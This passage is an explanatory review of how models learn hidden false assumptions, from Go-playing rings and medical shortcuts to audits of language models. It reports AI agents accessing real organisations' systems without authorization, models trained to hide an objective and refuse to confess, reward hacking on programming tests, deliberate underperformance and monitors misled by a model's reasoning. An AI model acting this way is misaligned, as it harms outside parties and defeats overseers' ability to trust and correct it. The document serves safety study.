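The right repair depends on the diagnosis. If the map is wrong, the training data needs to cover more of the city, and if the model loses its place, it needs more long rides in training or a better way of tracking its position. To improve tracking, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, proposed training a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. In a comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, this method raised the share of streets they could recover from the model's activations from 82% to 95%, but raised success with detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training models to predict several turns at once improved same-place scores and success with detours, although it tried detours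 at only 1% of turns.

### Planets without gravity

When a model makes hardly any errors, researchers can give it a new task and study its errors there. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

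The simulations used Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see whether the model's predictions depended on this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small number of examples to give the force instead of the position. A model that already worked with forces should learn this quickly. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor.

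They then repeated this with about 10,000 simulated systems and had a computer search for a formula that fitted the predicted forces. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, and none made physical sense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law for all five samples, so the examples contained enough information to recover it.

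One can predict a planet's position without knowing the forces on it, by fitting an ellipse to its past positions and continuing along it. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. But the failure on the new task does not show that the model used this method, or even that it lacked information about the forces. As with the taxi model, it might have had the information but not used it properly.

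Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a likely cause in the trained model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the model had to learn from the data which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of the coordinates from the model's representations of the symbols had an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A model that represents positions this imprecisely cannot calculate distances well, and it needs them to calculate the force.

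Liu and colleagues then trained new models on a simpler version of the task that used ordinary decimal coordinates and added noise to the past positions. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they received as input.

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

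The result for two positions makes sense mathematically. If r₀ and r₁ are the last two positions and t is the short time between them, the next position is approximately

2r₁ − r₀ + t² × acceleration.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the rest is due to gravity. Two points are too few to determine an ellipse, so the model has to work out the acceleration in some form. With 100 positions, it can fit the ellipse instead, which made its predictions more accurate because noise in any single position mattered less.

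These readings come from probes, so they do not prove that the models use either quantity. They still support the main claim of Vafa and colleagues, that nearly perfect predictions need not depend on the law that produced the data. They also suggest a hidden assumption, that nothing but its sun pulls on a planet. A planet follows an exact ellipse only under this condition, which always held in the original simulations because they left out the attraction between planets. A model that continues ellipses should mispredict a planet's path if a large body passes nearby, while one that calculates forces could in principle allow for it. Liu and colleagues expect a difference of this kind but did not test it.

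### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play it by rewarding it only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the network usually ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still skilfully avoiding the obstacles. Further tests suggested that it had learned to move right rather than, for example, to look for the wall behind the coin.

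*CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a network trained in this way got the coin in 59% of levels with the coin in a new place. A player that ignored the coin would have run into it in 55.5% of levels, so the network's score alone would have misleadingly suggested partial success.

A little variety in training was enough for networks to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that the network did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a network trained with coins throughout the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

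### Errors to study and a guess at what to vary

Studying errors works only if the model makes some, and a deployed system's errors may do harm before anyone studies them. The Collatz models were easy to study this way because even the best one failed on about 250 of the 100,000 test numbers. Suppose a better model could run the first loop up to 30 times. Only about one random odd number in a billion needs more than that, so the model would almost certainly pass the same test without an error. It would still falsely assume that 30 runs are always enough.

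Researchers can look for errors they would be unlikely to find by chance, by moving a coin, forcing a detour or asking for a force instead of a position. But they have to guess what to change. Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin because they had always put it in the same place. Nobody has a list of everything that happens to stay the same across a large collection of text or photographs.

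Sorting a model's errors by the wrong property can hide a pattern completely. Charton and Narayanan sorted their test numbers by remainders after division by powers of two. If they had sorted the base-27 model's numbers by their last digit in base 27, which may seem more natural, they would have found an accuracy of about 71% for every digit, because that digit contains no information about how a number ends in binary. They had a reason to try powers of two because mathematicians have studied the Collatz sequence for decades. Where there is no such theory, researchers may have to look inside the model for ideas, as Anthropic's researchers did when they found attention heads that measure line length and decided to try "@@".

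## False assumptions discovered in use

If nobody guesses which inputs to vary, a false assumption can go undetected until the system runs under conditions its developers did not choose. This has happened, or nearly happened, in hospitals, in the game of Go and with AI agents.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another system, which produced readable rules, learned the surprising rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

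*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a learned rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The rule described the data correctly, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. The hidden assumption was that patients would get the same care as similar patients had in the past. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have made this assumption false.

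Testing the model on other patients from the same records could not have exposed the fault, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. Suppose that 10% of other patients die, and that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care but 20% would die without it. A model that predicts 5% for asthma patients, half the risk of other patients, passes every test on past records, but its prediction is only a quarter of the true risk for asthma patients whom a hospital sends home.

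The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on the same kind of data, and it was about as accurate as the best of the less readable methods they compared it with. It adds up a separate contribution from each variable, and from some pairs of variables:

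log odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + …

Doctors can look at a graph of each contribution and set the one for asthma to zero. This model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, and that a history of heart disease or chest pain does too, probably for similar reasons. In this case, inspecting the model revealed the fault before it could harm anyone. But the doctors had to recognize that the rule was medically absurd, and they might well have accepted a false rule that sounded plausible.

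### Hospital marks on chest X-rays

Image networks do not list how much each input contributes to a prediction. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A network could also identify an image's source with over 99.9% accuracy. One possible clue is the metal marker technicians place in the picture to show left and right.

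Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 92% of the images with pneumonia but only 20% of those without. A program that ignored the lungs and scored every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have an AUC (the chance of scoring a random image with pneumonia above a random one without) of

0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86.

The first term covers pairs in which the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH. In the other pairs that contribute, both images come from the same source, so the program can only guess. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those sources, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University. Other differences between the hospitals may explain some of the drop.

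DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Images of patients with COVID-19 came from different collections than images of patients without it. Networks trained on them were almost perfect on new images from the same collections but did much worse on images from other hospitals, which was enough to reveal the fault. Heat maps and altered images helped the researchers explain it by showing cues the networks used, including text at the edges of the images and the position of the patients' shoulders.

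Newer medical systems can pass tests for the wrong reasons too. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Readiness* that leading AI models often answered questions about a medical image correctly even without the image. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read medical images.

### Rings of stones in Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player.

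Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but had no access to the weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early. When the researchers blocked that trick, it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones, and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

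| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move, and examining 10 million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacking program loses to amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the method from the program's games and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes him as an amateur.

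Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that no human player could expect to beat. People have since used the method against several more.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed an explanation. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. A simple way such a network could count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own to the count from the neighbour on one side and pass the total to the neighbour on the other. This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree, but in a ring the count can return to where it started and include the same liberties again. A ring with three liberties left would appear to have six after two circuits and nine after three, so it would look safe.

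If this is right, the network's hidden assumption is that a group never loops back on itself. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method. Wu also found that KataGo usually evaluated a position correctly after an edit broke the ring, even if the stones inside were still surrounded.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions, one with a ring and one without, that differed by a single stone. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25 but clearly different in a few parts of layer 26. A version of KataGo trained to resist the attack differed from the original in much the same parts. These results show where the network's treatment of rings changes, but they don't establish that it counts liberties in the way Wu suggests.

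In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a strong Go program with a transformer to test whether convolution caused the weakness. In a transformer, any point on the board can draw information directly from any other. A retrained attacker still beat the program with rings, so convolution cannot be the whole cause. The researchers suggest that self-play may be responsible, because a program that plays only itself never plays an opponent that exploits its blind spots.

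Self-play may not be the whole cause either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a million games between people. The original attacker beat it in 70% of games that began with a ring on the board. Large rings are rare in human games as well as in self-play, and this rarity may matter more than the training method. When Ju and colleagues replaced three of the network's ten blocks with transformer blocks, the attacker's success fell to 24%. They did not retrain the attacker against the new network, and retraining has defeated every other defence.

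KataGo's developers began their own defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against it, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But attackers retrained against the defended programs did much better.

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Games a retrained ring attacker won |
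|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. A newly trained attacker beat the program that had been through nine rounds in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. The retrained attackers used rings of different sizes or with different stones inside. People find these rings about equally easy to defend against, so the programs seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring instead of rings in general.

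Many players had used KataGo since 2019 without discovering the weakness. The search that found it took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. Examining the network's internals could in principle have been quicker. If someone had recovered a procedure that passes liberty counts from stone to stone, they could have deduced that it fails on rings, just as one can deduce that a single Pizza circle fails on opposite numbers. But nobody has recovered KataGo's procedure, even now that researchers know which positions to study.

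### Agents that discounted the real world

AI agents are language models that carry out long tasks by running commands and reading the results. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude agents gained unauthorized access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

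*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed the attacks to Claude's belief that the real targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic revised this account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) because the first report had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The false premise about internet access came from people, which makes the first mistakes understandable but does not explain why models held to it for hours as evidence against it accumulated.

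The clearest example is Claude Mythos 5, which often assumed that it was working in a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its commands one at a time, without the earlier part of the task. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only about 1% of them as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest. The model could therefore recognise the evidence that the systems were real, but it rarely did so during the task.

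Anthropic also edited the records of the incidents and reran the models from just before the harmful actions. Claude Opus 4.7, which was involved in another incident, responded to different changes than Mythos 5 did.

| Model | What Anthropic added | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | It said the system might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often (about 45%) |
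| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | It never continued by the same route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | It engaged with the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost always only reading data |
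| Opus 4.7 | An instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had described its target as a real company. It assumed it had permission because it could reach the company from the test and the company's name was almost the same as the fictional target's. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, involved in the fourth incident, never called its surroundings simulated either. Only Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model held to the idea that they were in a simulation. All four models shared a broader assumption, that whatever they could reach from the test was part of it.

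Mythos 5 also tended to continue what it was already doing. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped it in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. The model still had the instruction, but its own recent actions seemed to influence it more.

This habit may come partly from training. Many of Claude's training tasks take place on imitation websites and applications, so a model that concludes during training that it is in a simulation is usually right. Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation in about 0.025% of its training episodes. But this became less common as training went on, which suggests that training did not consistently reward it.

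Anthropic had also removed some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because the exercises seemed to make the model lazy. In later tests, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 on a scale from 1 (least biased reasoning) to 10 (most biased), while a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8. Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake, although it has not found a single root cause of the biased reasoning.

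Anthropic's pre-release tests had never combined mixed evidence about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Adding such tests solves only part of the problem. A model that assumes it is in a simulation is right in every simulated test, so these tests cannot directly show what it will do when that assumption is false. When Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all of these harmful runs, the models treated at least part of the situation as fake.

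Anthropic found the incidents by searching records of past tests. Looking inside the models would probably have given only a weak warning. Anthropic examined 234 actions during which Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated, using a tool that translates activations into text. In 19% of them, the translation suggested that something was real. Anthropic treats this as inconclusive because the tool can produce false text.

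One automatic monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, which misled it into judging that nothing real was at risk. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

Anthropic believes that cutting the tests off from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four incidents. Doing so would have required no knowledge of what the models had learned. But this kind of behaviour also occurred in a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which internet access was deliberate. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

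### Equal scores, different procedures

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a general reason why ordinary tests miss such faults. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently under other conditions. Something as arbitrary as the random initial weights may determine which of these models the developers get.

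One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and recover at a rate γ. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows in proportion to

e^((β − γ)t),

where t is the time in days. Early case counts therefore reveal only the difference between the two rates. For example, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 fit the early data exactly as well as β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1. But the first pair implies that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 15%. More data from the same early period would not help to choose between them.

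D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image network that differed only in their random starting points and other chance events. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the usual test and over 2 percentage points on pixelated versions of the images. Networks that detected eye disease equally well in photographs from familiar cameras also differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data.

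Networks with the same test score can therefore have learned different procedures, like the networks that added perfectly by different methods. Developers can train several copies of a network and study the inputs on which they disagree. This can reveal an assumption that only some of the copies make, but not one that they all share. Several independently developed Go programs, for example, misjudged rings of stones in the same way.

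## Tests of detection methods on models with planted flaws

People eventually found the false assumptions behind the failures in hospitals, Go and cybersecurity tests, but nobody knows how many others they missed. To measure how often a detection method misses faults, researchers deliberately build faults into models and check whether the method finds them. The results depend heavily on what the searcher knows in advance, because looking for a particular cue is much easier than looking for anything that might be wrong.

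### Planted cues in images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image networks to judge a child's age group from a hand X-ray, assess knee X-rays, and name a dog's breed. They planted three cues: a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In the training images for each flawed network, the cue appeared only on images with one particular answer. For example, the researchers pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

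To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had placed in other groups. They called the network flawed if more than 85% of these images then moved to the group linked with the cue, and clean if fewer than 10% did so for every cue. They then tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Heat maps** show which parts of an image most affect the network's answer.
- **Concept scores** measure how much the answer depends on a property that the user has defined, such as stripes.
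- **Influential examples** are the training images that most affected the answer to a new image.

When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the heat maps worked fairly well. On the hand X-rays, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. Concept scores also revealed the tag and the stripes. Both methods were poor at detecting the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

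Someone who does not know about the tag has no reason to define a concept for it or to select images that contain it. For ordinary concepts, such as clinical signs, a statistical test detected no difference between the scores of the flawed and clean networks. Heat maps for images without the tag differed between flawed and clean networks, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four mapping methods on hand X-rays. But a person who has only the flawed network cannot make that comparison, and these maps cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image.

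Heat maps also raised false alarms, which could easily have led a user to reject a good network. When the researchers gave clean networks images with the tag, the maps highlighted the tag even though these networks did not rely on it. The maps' similarity to the ideal map for a flawed network was 0.41 to 0.63 for the X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 for the dogs.

Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a network that named dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. The table gives the median ratings for the flawed network.

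| What participants saw | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but only those who saw concept scores and knew about the cues rejected the network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, uses a different measure and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

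### Letting a program propose the cues

A program can propose the cues when nobody knows which ones to test. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did this in *UNMASK* for networks that classify text. In their main test, the network classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Nobody planted flaws in this data, but earlier researchers had documented several, which served as known answers to check against. For example, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears.

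1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each as a line of code that returns true or false.
2. The program keeps the patterns that are linked to a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. It checks whether the network chooses that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the meaning, and the program measures whether the network's probability for the label falls.

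The program confirmed that the network BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and that a related network, RoBERTa, relied on six. RoBERTa did not rely on cues for contradiction that BERT used, although both had learned from the same data. On a task of classifying reviews as positive or negative, the program's results indicated that the network relied on none of the patterns. The edits therefore distinguish the patterns a network uses from those that are only present in the data.

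The program also rediscovered the best-known flaws in the data, but the language model that proposed the patterns had probably been trained on descriptions of those flaws, which weakens this evidence. The method can only find assumptions that someone could express as a short test on the text.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, searched the weights instead. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on narrower data. Earlier researchers had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, but not when they presented the same code as teaching material. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the harmful answers to a malicious attitude that the original examples shared, which the model learned along with the task.

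They assume that the attitude pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while different parts of the task push in different directions. The largest single direction in the total change should then be the attitude. For a large dataset, they proved that

match ≥ 1 − 2m / (s√r),

where a match of 1 means that the method has found exactly the right direction. Here s is the strength of the unwanted push, m is the strength of the task's average push, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If m is a tenth of s and r is 25, the match is at least 0.96. If m equals s and r is 4, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

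After finding this direction, the researchers discarded the fine-tuned model and repeated the training while blocking changes along that direction. In a 32-billion-parameter model, this removed all the harmful answers and kept 98% of the improvement at writing insecure code. In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the same method cut harmful answers to about a fifth.

People can use the method without specifying the flaw in advance, though they still have to judge whether the direction it finds is a flaw. The method is meant to find something the model learned alongside the task. The invoice reader's assumption that the day comes first in a date is part of how it does the task, so the method would probably not isolate it.

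False assumptions would be easier to find if models were unsure of the answers that depend on them. Wang, Dong and colleagues tested this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) with 20,000 fictional people, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. A person's surname determined each fact with probability ρ, and otherwise the fact was random. The researchers then asked the models about people missing from the training data and tried to detect invented answers from the models' uncertainty or with probes.

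Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but most failed when it was 0.9. At that level, a guess from the surname is right at least nine times in ten, so high confidence is usually justified, but the model is just as confident when the guess is wrong. Models with a billion weights did no better than ones with 100 million. Training models to say "I don't know" also became less effective as ρ rose.

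Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-5 and three other models. They estimated how strongly the subjects of a question and of the model's answer are associated by counting how often both appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The models were more confident in their wrong answers when the association was stronger. Counting shared articles is an indirect measure of association, but the result is consistent with KataGo's 99% confidence shortly before it lost a ring of stones.

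### A hidden objective

Researchers have also planted objectives in language models. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an "auditing game" in which four teams investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku without knowing what was wrong with it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers planted the objective, which concerned reward models, the networks that score a chat model's answers during training.

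1. The model read invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate, and another was an aversion to advising people to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The hidden objective was to do whatever reward models would score highly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier success at this task relied crucially on access to the training data, which contained documents describing the flaw. Anyone who searched the data for "reward model" would find these documents almost immediately. Most natural flaws are not described in any such document, and outsiders can seldom search a company's training data.

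People cannot play the game again once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues replaced them with AI agents later in 2025. The agents succeeded with a sparse dictionary trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. The dictionary may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search for text that revealed the flaw.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave agents a tool that translates activations into text. With it, agents could identify the objective without any training data, even though the tool had not been trained on the invented documents either. A sparse dictionary trained on similarly general text revealed individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not the idea connecting them. The researchers had widened the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which seems reasonable but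 may have favoured their tool.

Agents that could search only the early training text, which included the invented documents, did better than those that could search all the training data. The agents with all the data seemed to expect the fault to come from the later stages of training and mostly looked there.

### Scores on 56 models

One planted objective is too small a sample for comparing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour with example conversations or with documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right.

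Every agent could chat with the model. The most useful additional tools made the model continue raw text outside a chat, write the user's next message, or start its reply with words the agent had chosen.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
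| Chosen opening words, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automatic prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Records of conversations held by another automatic tester | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The techniques helped only when another model wrote a large and varied set of prompts for them. Without this help, agents never tried continuing raw text in two thirds of the runs where this technique was available. Pushing models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads.

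Tools that look inside the model had mixed results. On the easiest models, the five tools raised success from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. But they were very useful in some cases. With chat alone, agents noticed one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. A sparse dictionary raised this to eight and an activation oracle to 14, while two of the methods with automatic prompts reached 15. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an activation oracle as a fine-tuned copy of a model that answers questions about activations placed in its prompt.

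An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test answers. The sparse dictionary showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

These scores are little help in judging how often the agents would raise false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour. An agent could also make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so it could sometimes have succeeded by listing common faults. By including clean networks, Adebayo and colleagues discovered that heat maps often highlight a cue that the network does not use. Working from outside the model may not always be an advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game in which searchers who saw only inputs and outputs could not identify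 models that deliberately underperformed.

### Translating activations into text

The tool that found the objective without training data is a natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes it as replacing a sparse dictionary's learned list of features with ordinary English. Its two parts are both built from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation (here, the whole list of numbers for one token at one layer) and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor produces an estimate of the activation from this description alone.

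Both parts first practise on summaries of text that another model has written, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. Training then rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the quality of the copy as

1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation),

using squared errors. If these errors are 3 and 10, the score is 0.7. Their autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the practice stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

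The two parts could have developed a private code, so a good copy does not prove that the description means what it appears to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they rewrote the description to be about a mouse and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

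The tool has also helped to trace a fault that nobody planted, though the model's answers had already revealed that something was wrong. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it answered. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples.

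The descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the text the model was reading. Auditors usually care most about claims about what the model was "thinking", but nobody can look that up.

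*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) identifies a gap in the training method that allows invented claims. Two descriptions that lead to the same reconstruction earn the same reward, even if one of them is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

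Findings differ on whether more training increases false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat in the autoencoders for Claude, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased with training. Chen proposes training the verbalizer to describe a range of possible activations instead of a single one. In tests on three families of open models, this limited the growth in unsupported details without making the descriptions less useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) presents extensions that reduce the number of false claims and let the tool use several layers and tokens at once. All the test scores in that study improved early in training, but longer training could lower some of the scores on auditing tasks.

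What an autoencoder's descriptions reveal also depends on the layer it reads. In the auditing game, descriptions from an autoencoder that read a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while descriptions from those that read a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. An autoencoder also needs a lot of computation, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which tokens to examine.

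In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect a model's activations directly has become more urgent. Natural language autoencoders still need improvement. Their descriptions have led researchers to explanations they could then confirm by other means, but a description with nothing suspicious in it is a poor reason to trust a model.

### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

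Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models with natural flaws, because fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model. Success also varied widely with how the models were trained. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but in only 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On these hardest models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

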